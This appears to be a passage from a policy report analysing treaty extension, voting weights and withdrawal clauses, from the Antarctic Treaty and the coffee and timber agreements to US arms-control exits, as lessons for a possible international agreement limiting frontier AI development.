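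Supporters of the restraint therefore have good reason to defeat an unwelcome change at the conference. If they let it pass and then refuse to ratify it, the old rules stay in force but every party gains the right to withdraw. Under the Protocol, seven of the original 26 can block a change by withholding their votes. The seven countries that claim territory in Antarctica were all among the original 26, so together they could block a mining amendment even if every other state favoured it.

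The exit right also weakens a lone holdout. Suppose that after 2048 a conference adopts mining rules and 25 of the 26 states ratify them. The last state can keep the ban in force for at least five years from adoption by refusing to ratify. After that, states that want to mine may have left the Protocol, and neither the ban nor the new rules would bind them. The holdout may prefer mining under agreed rules to that outcome.

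A stalled amendment could also do lasting damage, because the right to withdraw under Article XII has no end date. A party may give notice of withdrawal "at any time after" the two years have passed. On that wording, after one failed amendment, any party could quit the treaty on two years' notice from then on. The Protocol uses similar language.

Members may therefore avoid even useful amendments for fear of making withdrawal possible. The Antarctic parties have largely worked around this by making additional agreements. The Protocol supplements the treaty and expressly does not amend it, so its adoption could not trigger the time limit in Article XII. Binding measures under the treaty still need the approval of every Consultative Party, so progress is slow. Klotz notes that the parties generally agreed in 1977 that they should make more of their meeting documents available, but took ten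 years to adopt a policy.

### Why the treaty has lasted

The Antarctic Treaty has lasted partly because it continues by default and has never come up for renewal. Since 1991, any Consultative Party could have begun the exit procedure with a single letter, but none has done so, and the rule has therefore never been tested by a state seriously trying to leave. *The U.S. and Antarctica*, a law article from before 1991, judged a review that year unlikely because no Consultative Party had expressed a pressing reason for one.

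One explanation is that states had little to gain immediately from leaving. Klotz questions whether Antarctica was ever militarised, so the ban on bases and weapons tests took little away from anyone. Mining through thick ice, far from any port or power supply, would be extremely expensive. Governments give up almost nothing by reaffirming the mining ban while nobody is ready to mine, so their declarations are weak evidence of how they would act if mining became profitable. The United States proposed the 2016 resolution and led a reaffirmation of the ban at a 2023 meeting in Helsinki, according to Daily Maverick (2024).

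The treaty's treatment of territory gives its members a stronger reason to stay. Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and Britain claim territory in Antarctica, and some of their claims overlap. The United States and Russia recognise none of these claims but maintain that they have a basis for making their own, as the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023) explains. Article IV preserves all these positions without deciding between them. It also bars new or larger claims while the treaty is in force, and nothing a state does during that time can strengthen or weaken a claim.

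Without Article IV, each country would have to worry that a rival's new research station might become evidence of ownership. Before the treaty, territorial disputes led to incidents at Hope Bay and Deception Island. A state that left the treaty would risk reopening these disputes and could not easily use the stations it had built since 1961 to support a claim. The historian Beck quotes a judgement that the parties gained little from the treaty, but that "what they all variously stood to lose without it made the exercise worthwhile".

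Klotz thought in 1990 that the question of sovereignty could still undo the treaty. The Australian legal scholar Donald Rothwell told Daily Maverick in 2025 that interest in a territorial claim or in mining could lead the United States to abandon it. The exit rule would get its first serious test if a powerful government came to value Antarctic land or minerals more than the settlement that Article IV protects.

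### What a valuable technology would lack

Negotiators could copy the Antarctic default into an agreement on a contested technology such as advanced AI by giving it no end date, letting any major party call a review, and allowing withdrawal only if an adopted change failed to take effect. But states would have more to gain by leaving such an agreement than by leaving the Antarctic Treaty. A company or an army can use a more capable AI system as soon as it is ready, so the leading state would give up something valuable every year it stayed.

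Technology also has no close equivalent of the frozen claims. The Antarctic parties could agree that a station built during the treaty would not count as evidence of ownership. Parties to a technology treaty cannot set aside their gains in the same way, because a state that leaves can use whatever its researchers have learned and whatever computing hardware it has accumulated. Leaving the Antarctic Treaty would revive disputes that no state could be sure of winning, whereas a state with a clear technical lead may expect to win the race that follows its departure from a technology treaty.

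A long delay before withdrawal would also be harder to accept in an AI treaty. The United States agreed to a Protocol that it could not leave for at least 55 years after it took effect, but nobody was about to extract the resources it covered. If a government's lead in AI was only a few months, a minimum wait of four or five years could last several times longer than the lead. That government might refuse to join on those terms, or join and later leave without waiting.

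The limits in an AI treaty would also need to change more often. A ban on military bases means much the same now as it did in 1961, but a limit on computing power for AI could become too loose or too strict within a few years. Under the Antarctic rule, if a conference adopted a new limit and it did not enter into force within two or three years, every party would gain a right to leave. Drafters could avoid this by letting a technical body adjust the figures without amending the treaty, but the leading state would then want a say over that body.

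## Weighted votes and states whose consent is required

After 2048, the parties to the Antarctic mining ban can lift it only if 26 particular states all ratify the change. Lawyers might call this designated-party consent, meaning that a decision requires the agreement of named states, or of a named class of states, but not of every party. Negotiators can also give some states more votes than others. Either arrangement can let a leading state decide whether a treaty continues, or prevent it from doing so, depending on what the parties are voting on.

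### Consent to extend and consent to end

Two similar clauses can name the same states but have opposite defaults. If a treaty expires in 2036 unless states A and B agree to extend it, A can end the treaty by refusing. If the treaty continues after 2036 unless A and B agree to end it, A can keep it in force by refusing.

In the five-state example, continuation is worth −2 to the leading state, +3 each to B and C, +2 to D and +1 to E. A veto over extension gives the leading state the same bargaining power as unanimity does. If the treaty instead continues unless the leading state and B both agree to end it, the leading state must pay B at least 3 to agree. Ending the treaty is worth only 2 to the leading state, so the treaty continues.

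The choice of named states matters. If the clause named E instead of B, the leading state could buy E's consent for slightly more than 1 and end a treaty worth 8 to B, C and D, unless those three paid E more to refuse. Naming both B and E would raise the price of release to 4. But any named state could also stop the others from relaxing a limit that had become pointless.

### Amendment vetoes in the UN Charter, the NPT and the IMF

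The best-known clauses requiring particular states' consent apply to amendments. Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. With 193 members, that means at least 129 ratifications, and any permanent member can block an amendment by not ratifying it.

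Article 109 of the UN Charter provides for a general conference to review the Charter. Two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine of the fifteen Security Council members can call one, so no permanent member can prevent it from meeting. The conference's proposals take effect only if all five permanent members ratify them.

The veto applies to ratification, not to the Assembly's vote. When the Assembly adopted an amendment in 1963 to enlarge the Security Council, France and the Soviet Union voted against it, and Britain and the United States abstained. But all five permanent members had ratified it by 1965.

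Article VIII of the NPT gives a larger group a veto over amendments. A majority of all the parties must approve an amendment, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency when the proposal is circulated. The same states must then ratify it. Once in force, an amendment binds only the parties that have ratified it, so a nuclear-weapon state has two protections against new obligations.

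The United States can block any amendment to the founding articles of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), although the articles do not name it as a state whose consent is required. An amendment normally needs the acceptance of three-fifths of the members, with 85 per cent of the total votes. The United States has about 16.5 per cent, so the other members together have only 83.5 per cent. No other member has close to 15 per cent. The threshold was 80 per cent until an amendment raised it in 1978, when the American share had fallen to around 20 per cent.

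The American veto has caused long delays. In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved an amendment that changed how members choose the Fund's executive board. It took effect only in January 2016, a month after the US Congress approved it.

In all these cases, a refusal leaves the existing text in force. The Charter and the IMF's articles have no expiry date, so no state can end them by blocking an amendment. If the Charter had been set to expire after fifty years unless amended, any permanent member could have ended it in 1995 by blocking the amendment. New START had roughly this problem in 2026, when a second extension would have required an amendment.

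The NPT's drafters set separate rules for amendment and extension. Article X.2 gave the nuclear-weapon states no special vote on extension, so the 90 votes needed in 1995 could in principle have come entirely from states without nuclear weapons.

### Coffee agreements

Commodity agreements provide the clearest examples of extension by weighted vote. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *International Coffee Agreement 1983* (1986) used export quotas to prevent large swings in coffee prices. Exporting countries shared 1,000 votes and importing countries another 1,000. Each member had a few basic votes, and most of the rest depended on how much coffee it had exported or imported over the previous four years. No member could hold more than 400 votes.

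The council, on which every member sat, could extend the agreement for as long as it chose. An extension needed the support of 58 per cent of the members, holding at least 70 per cent of the votes in each group. A country with more than 300 votes could therefore block one alone.

Brazil was the largest exporter, with 31 per cent of the main export quota in 1983–84. If votes had followed those quotas, Brazil would have had about 250 of the exporters' 1,000 votes, because basic votes and a small allocation to minor exporters were deducted first. It would have needed an ally to block an extension, and Colombia's votes, about 130, would have been enough to do so.

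The 1983 agreement had an unusual procedure to stop a single country from blocking decisions that needed a two-thirds majority in each group. If three or fewer exporters or importers defeated a proposal, the council could vote again within 48 hours, and then a third time if no more than two were still blocking it. If only one exporter or one importer blocked the proposal on the third vote, it passed, however many votes that country had. This procedure did not apply to extensions, which had their own voting rule.

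A successful vote also did not bind the minority. Any country that had not notified its acceptance by the time the extension began dropped out of the agreement.

An extension also did not guarantee that the export quotas would continue. The council had to set them separately, by a two-thirds majority in each group, and if it failed to do so they were normally suspended. In July 1989 the members could not agree on how to share the quotas, so they suspended them and extended the agreement without them.

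The 2007 agreement has no export quotas. Its text, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 16 June 2008 on the signing and conclusion* (2008), keeps the two groups of 1,000 votes each. The agreement's council tries to reach consensus and, if it fails, a decision needs 70 per cent of the votes cast in each group. The council can extend the agreement's ten-year term one or more times, by up to eight years in total.

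A country that does not accept an extension must say so in writing before the extension begins, and then ceases to be a party. A country that does nothing remains a party, whereas under the 1983 rule it would have dropped out. The newer rule therefore combines extension by majority vote with automatic rollover for each member.

The agreement took effect on 2 February 2011. The International Coffee Council's *Extension of the International Coffee Agreement 2007* (2025) prolongs it to 1 February 2028, which leaves one of the eight years allowed for extensions. The council approved a replacement in June 2022, but governments needed more time to complete the procedures for bringing it into force. According to the council's *Draft resolution on the extension of the International Coffee Agreement 2007* (2025), the two-year extension followed a communication from the European Union, which votes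 as a single member.

Under the 2007 agreement, no member may hold two-thirds or more of its group's votes, but a member with slightly more than 30 per cent can still block a decision. A large member may also be able to block one by staying away, because the council can act only if members with at least two-thirds of the votes in each group are present. Otherwise it must defer the matter to its next session, which may be enough to end the agreement if it is about to expire.

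### The timber agreement at the end of 2026

The International Tropical Timber Agreement 2006 also gives producers 1,000 votes in total and consumers another 1,000. Of the producers' votes, 400 are shared equally between Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean, 300 depend on each country's share of tropical forest, and 300 depend on the value of its timber exports. African producers then pool their votes and divide them equally. Each consumer has 10 votes, plus additional votes based on its imports.

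These formulas limit the influence of the largest traders. A producer with large timber exports gains votes directly from them only in the allocation of the last 300. A consumer's votes can grow by no more than 5 per cent from one two-year period to the next, so a sudden rise in imports does not quickly give it a veto.

Extension requires a special vote. At least two-thirds of the producer votes cast and at least 60 per cent of the consumer votes cast must be in favour. Those votes must come from at least half of the members voting in each group. Abstentions do not count as votes cast. Members that have not paid their contributions cannot vote, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27–31 October 2025* (2025).

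The agreement took effect on 7 December 2011 for ten years, and the council can extend it twice, for five years and then for three. The council used the five-year extension in 2021. According to the International Tropical Timber Council's *Further Extension of the International Tropical Timber Agreement, (ITTA) 2006* (2024), it approved the three-year extension on 27 May 2024 without holding a meeting. That extension runs from 7 December 2026 to 6 December 2029.

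An EU document published by EU Monitor states that no extension is possible after that date, but this is true only of ordinary extensions. Under Article 44, if the members have negotiated a replacement by then and it has not yet taken effect, the council can extend the old agreement until it does. This gives the members more time to ratify the replacement, but it does not help if they have failed to agree on a new text.

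The negotiators have three years to produce a text. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reports that the council planned the first meeting of the committee preparing the negotiations for its November 2026 session in Yokohama. The deadline can move only if the negotiators finish the text or amend the agreement, so it should put some pressure on them.

The timber agreement does not let members opt out of an extension. A country that votes against one and loses remains bound, but it can withdraw at any time on 90 days' notice.

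| | Coffee 1983 | Coffee 2007 | Timber 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First term | Six years | Ten years | Ten years |
| Votes needed to extend | 70% in each group, from 58% of all members | 70% of those cast in each group | Two-thirds of producer votes and 60% of consumer votes cast, from at least half the members voting in each group |
| Extensions allowed | Any length | Up to eight years in total | Five years, then three, and a bridge to a finished successor |
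| A member that does nothing | Drops out | Stays bound | Stays bound |
| A member that objects | Drops out | Can leave when the extension begins | Stays bound unless it withdraws |
| Notice to withdraw | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |

### What 40 per cent of the votes can block

A state can block a decision alone if the other states' votes fall short of the threshold. If a decision needs 85 per cent of the votes, for example, any state with more than 15 per cent has a veto.

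Suppose seven states have a treaty limiting some technology. The leading state has 40 per cent of the votes, two other developers of the technology have 20 per cent each, and four states that only use it have 5 per cent each. All seven states vote on whether to extend the treaty, which will lapse if they don't extend it.

The other six states together have 60 per cent, which is enough for a simple majority, so the leading state needs allies with at least another 10 per cent to block the extension. Under a two-thirds rule, 60 per cent is not enough, and the leading state can end the treaty alone. Under an 85 per cent rule, each of the other two developers can also end it alone, because the remaining states would have only 80 per cent.

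Now suppose the treaty requires separate majorities of developers and users, and each state's votes keep the same relative weight within its group. The leading state has 40 of the developers' 80 points, so it can block even a simple majority, which requires more than half. The other two developers and the four users each have a quarter of their group's votes, so under an 85 per cent rule all seven states have a veto.

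| Votes needed to extend | All votes counted together: who can block alone | Developers and users counted separately: who can block alone |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | Nobody | The leading state |
| Two-thirds | The leading state | The leading state |
| 85 per cent | All three developers | Every state |

Counting the groups separately always gives a state a larger share of its own group's vote than it would have of a combined vote, because the total is smaller. Drafters who want to avoid this must also change how they distribute votes. If they capped the leading state at 40 per cent of the developers' votes, it could no longer block a simple majority by itself, but it could still block a two-thirds vote.

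A small change in the threshold can matter as much as the cap. Extending the timber agreement requires two-thirds of the producers' votes and at least 60 per cent of the consumers' votes, so a producer with 40 per cent of its group's votes can block an extension but a consumer with the same share cannot. In both coffee agreements, 40 per cent of the votes in either group is enough to block an extension.

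All these results reverse if the vote is about ending the treaty. Under the two-thirds rule with a single count, the leading state's 40 per cent of the vote lets it end a treaty that needs a vote to continue, because it can block the extension. If the treaty continues unless two-thirds vote to end it, the leading state needs the support of other members with almost 27 per cent of the total vote, so a high threshold protects the treaty from the leading state.

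### Would a leading state join without a veto?

Powerful states often refuse to join an organisation in which others could outvote them. At the conference that drafted the UN Charter in 1945, smaller countries objected to the permanent members' veto. Tom Connally, an American senator and delegate, told them that they could defeat the veto only by defeating the Charter, and tore up a copy to make his point. A leading state that expects a treaty's continuation to be burdensome likewise has good reason to insist on a veto over extension.

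However, states have often accepted less control over continuation than over amendment. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the NPT, which let each of them block an amendment but not an extension. The permanent members of the UN Security Council accepted a Charter with no expiry date, so none of them can end it by withholding consent.

Commodity agreements also set different thresholds for amendments and extensions. Under the 1983 coffee agreement, an amendment needed acceptance by countries with 85 per cent of the exporters' votes and 80 per cent of the importers', while an extension needed 70 per cent in each group. The timber agreement also requires more for an amendment, at 75 per cent of the votes in each group, than for an extension. The thresholds in the 2007 coffee agreement are harder to compare, because an amendment needs two-thirds of the votes held by all members in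 each group and an extension needs 70 per cent of the votes cast.

The difference makes sense because an amendment can impose obligations that a state never accepted, while an extension only prolongs those it already has. A leading state that can veto tighter limits risks less by letting others decide whether the existing limits continue. The veto protects it only if amendment and extension are decided separately. Under the 1983 coffee agreement, the council could decide both at once by extending the agreement "with or without modification", though a member that disliked the changes could decline to accept them and drop out.

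The argument is much weaker if the main burden on a state is the treaty's continuation. The NPT let the nuclear powers keep their weapons, and the timber agreement expressly does not authorise restrictions on the timber trade. The coffee quotas did restrict exports, but they were meant to raise the exporters' earnings. A state that leads in a technology the treaty restricts might think that a veto over amendments does little to make up for losing its veto over extension. It would probably be more willing to give up the extension veto before it knew it would lead.

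A right to leave also makes being outvoted easier to accept. The United States left the 2007 coffee agreement in 2018, and the other members have since extended it several times. In January 2026 an American presidential memorandum (Federal Register, 2026) ordered withdrawal from the timber organisation as well. To end its membership, the United States must also give the United Nations written notice and wait 90 days. Once a member leaves, the timber council redistributes the votes among the remaining members, so its absence cannot block later extensions.

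## Why a leading state can usually leave anyway

Most treaties, including the coffee and timber agreements, give members some way to withdraw, and a government that loses a vote on extension can still use it. An extension rule can therefore keep a leading state in a treaty only if leaving by other means would also have serious disadvantages for that state.

### The cheapest way out

A state can free itself from a treaty's limits by refusing to renew the treaty, withdrawing from it, suspending its own performance, or breaking it. Each option burdens the state, and that burden includes the treaty's limits while the state waits to be released. A government that wants to leave will choose the least burdensome option, so the exit cost in the bargaining model, *w*, is the burden of that option.

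In the five-state example, the leading state loses 2 by staying. Suppose it would lose 0.2 by refusing to renew, 1 by withdrawing, 1.5 by suspending the treaty and 4 by openly breaking it. Under mutual consent, it refuses to renew unless the others pay it at least 1.8 to stay. If the drafters switch to a rule that raises the loss from non-renewal to 3, its best way out is to withdraw, and the smallest payment that keeps it in falls to 1. Raising the loss from non-renewal further, from 3 to 10, would not reduce that payment, because the state could still withdraw and lose only 1.

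| What the drafters make expensive | Refuse to renew | Withdraw | Suspend | Break openly | Cheapest exit | Smallest payment to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Non-renewal | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Non-renewal, even more | 10 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Non-renewal and withdrawal | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Non-renewal, withdrawal and suspension | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

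A leading state can lose less by violating a treaty secretly than by doing so openly. If a detected breach would mean a loss of 4, but the other states have only a 25 per cent chance of detecting it, the expected loss is 1, no more than the loss from withdrawing in the first row. Weak inspections can therefore make a strict exit clause ineffective.

A longer notice period adds only modestly to the leading state's loss from withdrawing. If the loss of 2 is spread evenly over a ten-year term, the state loses 0.2 for each year it stays in the treaty. Three months' notice therefore adds 0.05 to its loss from leaving, and two years' notice adds 0.4. The other states may still want the longer period because it gives them more time to prepare.

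*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) describes the resulting problem for negotiators. If leaving is too easy, states will do it whenever the treaty becomes inconvenient, but if it is too hard, they may refuse to join or break the treaty when it becomes more burdensome. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 although the UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, and several communist governments left UN agencies in the same way in the 1950s.

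A state that expects to become stronger also has reason to insist from the start on an easy exit. In *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, Meyer (2010) examines what other states concede to reach agreement with a rising power. They can make it easier for that power to leave by offering provisions such as withdrawal and sunset clauses.

### "Extraordinary events" and "supreme interests"

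Many arms control treaties, including the NPT and New START, use nearly the same clause to let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". An early version appears in the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. That treaty, the NPT and New START require three months' notice, while the ABM and INF treaties require six. Most later versions also require the party to describe the events.

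The important word in the clause is "decides". The legal scholar Abram Chayes, whom Helfer quotes, pointed out in 1972 that the clause leaves three questions entirely to the departing state: whether the events are extraordinary, whether they relate to the treaty, and whether they threaten its supreme interests. Other parties can call the stated reasons false or inadequate, but the clause gives them no vote and no tribunal to hear their objections.

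The duty to give reasons still has some effect. A government has to name a danger, not just say that it would gain by leaving, and its rivals, allies and voters can judge whether the danger is real. But a state with a large lead can usually find a danger to name, such as a competitor's research programme or a country outside the treaty.

### Three American exits

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave, citing the danger of missile attack by terrorists and hostile smaller states. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. The two presidents signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) in May 2002, during the notice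 period.

The US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took effect on 13 June 2002. Russia announced the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never entered into force. On 15 June, the United States began work on silos for missile interceptors in Alaska.

The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is probably the closest precedent for a leading state abandoning limits on its own technology. The United States was ahead in missile defence, the treaty stopped it from using that lead, and leaving did it little immediate harm. However, Russia was much weaker and wanted better relations, and the planned system could not have stopped a large Russian attack. Some of the harm came later, when Putin presented several new nuclear weapons in 2018 as Russia's answer to the withdrawal. A government that cares mainly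 about the next few years will give little weight to such delayed harm.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile, and Russia denied doing so. If the accusation was correct, Russia preferred violating the treaty secretly to withdrawing from it, because it could build the missile while the United States still observed the ban.

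On 2 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal. It also immediately suspended its obligations, citing Russia's breach, and Russia did the same in response. The notice period therefore restrained neither side. In March the US Defense Department announced that it would start making parts for missiles the treaty banned. The treaty ended on 2 August, and the United States tested a missile of the banned type 16 days later. Its NATO allies had publicly blamed Russia, so the withdrawal probably did little damage to US relations with them.

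Russia suspended New START in 2023, which allowed it to stop inspections without withdrawing. A long notice period for withdrawal gives little protection if a party can claim a right to suspend the treaty in the meantime.

The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. A member could leave on six months' notice without making any claim about its supreme interests, but the members had to hold a conference on the effects of the withdrawal. The United States gave notice on 22 May 2020, citing Russian restrictions on flights, and left on 22 November, after Donald Trump had lost the presidential election but before Joe Biden took office. If the treaty had required a year's notice, Biden could have cancelled the withdrawal before it took effect.

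Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass their flight data to the United States. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left in December 2021. The other members kept the treaty, so in the terms of the bargaining model, the first exit led to a second but not to a complete unraveling.

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, during a dispute over nuclear inspections. After talks with the United States, it suspended the notice on 11 June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. The following year, the two governments agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The notice period gave them time to negotiate and also gave North Korea a deadline it could use to press for concessions.

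The agreement collapsed in late 2002. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was reviving its old notice and would leave the treaty the next day, since only one day of the three-month notice period remained. Many governments and lawyers thought it had to give a new notice, in which case it could not have left before April. Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

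The dispute did not bring North Korea back. Ford, in an article for the Fletcher Forum, reports that China prevented the UN Security Council from acting on the withdrawal until North Korea's first nuclear test three years later. Several NPT members proposed ways to deter further withdrawals, but the proposals had little effect. The Security Council receives a departing state's explanation, but it cannot impose a penalty if a permanent member vetoes it. A permanent member that left the treaty could therefore veto any penalty against itself.

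North Korea was not a leading state and later suffered heavily under sanctions, which it apparently considered worth enduring for nuclear weapons. A leading state would probably face a smaller penalty, because other countries need its trade or protection.

### The mine-ban withdrawals

The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines has no end date. Under Article 20, a party can leave on six months' notice if it fully explains its reasons. It does not have to claim that its supreme interests are at stake.

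Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice in the summer of 2025. They argued that Russia, which had never joined the convention, had become a greater threat since its invasion of Ukraine. In March the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had jointly recommended withdrawal, and Finland announced its intention to follow two weeks later. Governments that leave together can share the criticism, and each can cite the others' decisions as evidence that the danger is real. Japan had also wanted others to join it when it gave notice under the Washington Naval Treaty in 1934, but no other power would.

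Article 20 also restricts withdrawal during war, when a government is most likely to want it. If a state is in an armed conflict when its six months end, it remains a party until the conflict is over. Ukraine, which is also a member, therefore could not withdraw in time to use mines lawfully in its current war. In July 2025 it instead notified the United Nations that it was suspending the convention, although the text does not provide for suspension.

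| Treaty | State | Notice | Exit | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM | United States | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | Russia abandoned START II |
| INF | United States | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 | The treaty ended; an American missile test followed |
| Open Skies | United States | 22 May 2020 | 22 November 2020 | Russia left in December 2021 |
| NPT | North Korea | 12 March 1993 | Suspended on 11 June 1993 | A nuclear freeze agreement in 1994 |
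| NPT | North Korea | 10 January 2003 | Disputed | A nuclear test and sanctions in 2006 |
| Mine ban | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | The convention continues for the other parties |
| Mine ban | Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | As above |
| Mine ban | Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | As above |

### How often states leave, and on what notice

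Withdrawals are unusual. Helfer reports 32,021 ratifications of multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, about 21 for each withdrawal he counted. The rate of withdrawal stayed roughly level or fell slightly over the period, but after 1975 some state still left a multilateral treaty about once every ten days.

Many of those exits were routine, such as those that happen automatically when a state ratifies a newer ILO convention. Helfer's count also omits some of the most relevant events: withdrawals from bilateral treaties such as the ABM Treaty, threats to withdraw, and withdrawal notices that governments cancelled before they took effect.

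The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied 493 international organisations and found about 200 withdrawals since 1945. Governments were more likely to leave when their interests diverged from those of the other members, or when other states had left. Nationalism was not the main cause. Most of these organisations do not restrict weapons or any other valuable technology, so the low total is weak evidence of how often a state would leave one that did.

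There is less evidence on notice periods. Finke recommends four months, which is at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied. The three months' notice in the NPT and New START is therefore shorter than in roughly seven out of ten of these agreements.

Helfer reports in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that Koremenos and Nau also found longer notice periods in treaties meant to solve an enforcement problem, in which each state is tempted to cheat while the others comply. Treaties meant to solve a commitment problem, in which a government wants to tie its own hands against later temptation, had longer waiting periods before anyone could leave. Arms control has an enforcement problem, so the three months' notice in the NPT and New START doesn't fit the general pattern. Governments may have valued a quick escape from danger more than advance warning of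 a rival's departure. The sample is mostly bilateral treaties, so it may not represent large arms control agreements well.

### The case that exit rules restrain governments

A withdrawal clause can still deter a government that is unsure whether to leave. The government must act openly, and its leaders may change their minds or lose office before the notice takes effect, as happened in Uruguay under the Rio Treaty.

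For example, Donald Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change, but no party could give notice during the agreement's first three years, and notice took another year to take effect. The United States therefore left only on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election that Trump lost. It rejoined under Joe Biden after 107 days (Huikuri 2023).

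However, the delay did more to preserve American membership than American climate policy. Trump announced that the United States would stop implementing the agreement immediately, and he could do so easily because the emissions targets were not legally binding. He could also have lawfully left sooner by withdrawing from the 1992 UN climate convention, which required only a year's notice and would have automatically ended American membership of the Paris Agreement too. He did not do so in his first term, perhaps because it would have meant giving up a treaty the Senate had approved. When he returned to office in 2025, the three-year waiting period was long over. He gave notice that January, and the United States left a year later.

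Governments also care about how withdrawal will affect future cooperation. Using data on all treaties registered with the United Nations, Schmidt found that after a state withdraws from a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. He attributes this more to damaged relations with those members than to a general reputation for unreliability. If he is right, a state that leaves a treaty that includes nearly all its important partners will lose more future cooperation than one that leaves a small agreement. But those partners may hesitate to punish a state they depend on.

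States that leave without a legal right sometimes regret it. Helfer describes how Indonesia and the communist governments that left UN agencies returned within a few years. They accepted that they had never formally ceased to be members, and often paid part of the dues for their absence. This suggests that leaving had harmed them in some way, though most wanted the organisations' benefits again. A state that has used its absence to develop a weapon can return without giving it up.

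A state can also give notice of withdrawal as a bargaining tactic. In 1965 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on airline liability, then cancelled the notice after winning the higher compensation limits it wanted for passengers. The notice period prevented a rupture. But a leading state that stays after such a threat may have done so in return for concessions, and anyone counting only withdrawals would see this as a success.

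The rarity of withdrawal cannot show that exit clauses restrain states from leaving. Suppose a treaty has 100 members, and 95 of them benefit from it and would stay under any rule. The treaty loses five members if the exit clause stops none of the others, and no members if it stops them all. Withdrawal is rare in both cases, so only the five states that want to leave provide evidence of the clause's effect. A leading state that would lose if the treaty continued is more like those five than like the average member.

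States also choose which treaties to join, and negotiators choose exit clauses partly according to how tempting they expect withdrawal to be. A strict clause will appear to work if no member wants to leave the treaty. Older treaties have had more time for members to leave. According to Helfer, 14 per cent of multilateral treaties concluded in 1945–49 have had at least one state withdraw, compared with 3.5 per cent of all those concluded after 1945. Counts of withdrawals also omit treaties that states ended in other ways, such as New START, whose limits no longer apply.

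### Domestic limits on withdrawal

National law can make leaving a treaty harder even when the treaty's own terms make it easy. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer 2019) refers to 39 countries whose constitutions give the legislature a role in withdrawing, either from all treaties or only from certain kinds.

Courts can enforce such limits. South Africa gave notice in October 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court (ICC). In February 2017 a South African court ruled that the government had needed parliament's approval, and the government revoked the notice in March. The ruling came before the withdrawal took effect because the ICC's founding treaty requires a year's notice. A three-month notice period would have ended before the ruling. Also in 2017, the UK Supreme Court held that the British government needed an act of Parliament before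 it could give notice to leave the European Union, and Parliament passed one within two months.

A legislature restrains a government only when the two disagree. Finland's parliament approved withdrawal from the mine-ban convention by 157 votes to 18, and the parliaments of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland also voted to leave.

In December 2023 the US Congress prohibited the president from suspending or withdrawing from the North Atlantic Treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. It also banned spending federal money on an unauthorised exit. The law makes withdrawal politically harder, but its legal force is uncertain because the Constitution contains no rule on who may end a treaty.

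US presidents have often withdrawn from treaties alone. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to President Jimmy Carter's termination of a defence treaty with Taiwan, without deciding who held the power to end it. A federal court likewise dismissed a suit by 32 members of Congress over President George W. Bush's withdrawal from the ABM treaty. A president who ignored the 2023 law could argue that the power is his alone, and a court might again decline to rule. Defenders of the law would reply that Carter and Bush had not acted against an express prohibition by Congress.

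A 2019 law required the administration to notify Congress 120 days before telling the other members of the Open Skies Treaty that the United States would withdraw. The Trump administration gave them notice without waiting the 120 days, and the Justice Department concluded that the requirement was unconstitutional.

A withdrawal notice that breaks domestic law might still take effect internationally. Helfer cites Villiger's view that states normally accept one another's declarations about who may act on their behalf. Under the North Atlantic Treaty, a departing member sends its notice to the US government, so if the United States withdrew, the same administration would send and receive the notice.

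The 2023 law also leaves easier alternatives to withdrawal. A president could keep the United States in NATO but bring troops home and say that it would do little if an ally were attacked. The treaty obliges each member to assist, but only by taking "such action as it deems necessary".

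## Extension rules for an AI agreement with one leading state

No treaty limits the development of frontier AI (the most capable current systems). The designs for one come from researchers. The United States and China have so far agreed only to hold talks.

### The US–China dialogue

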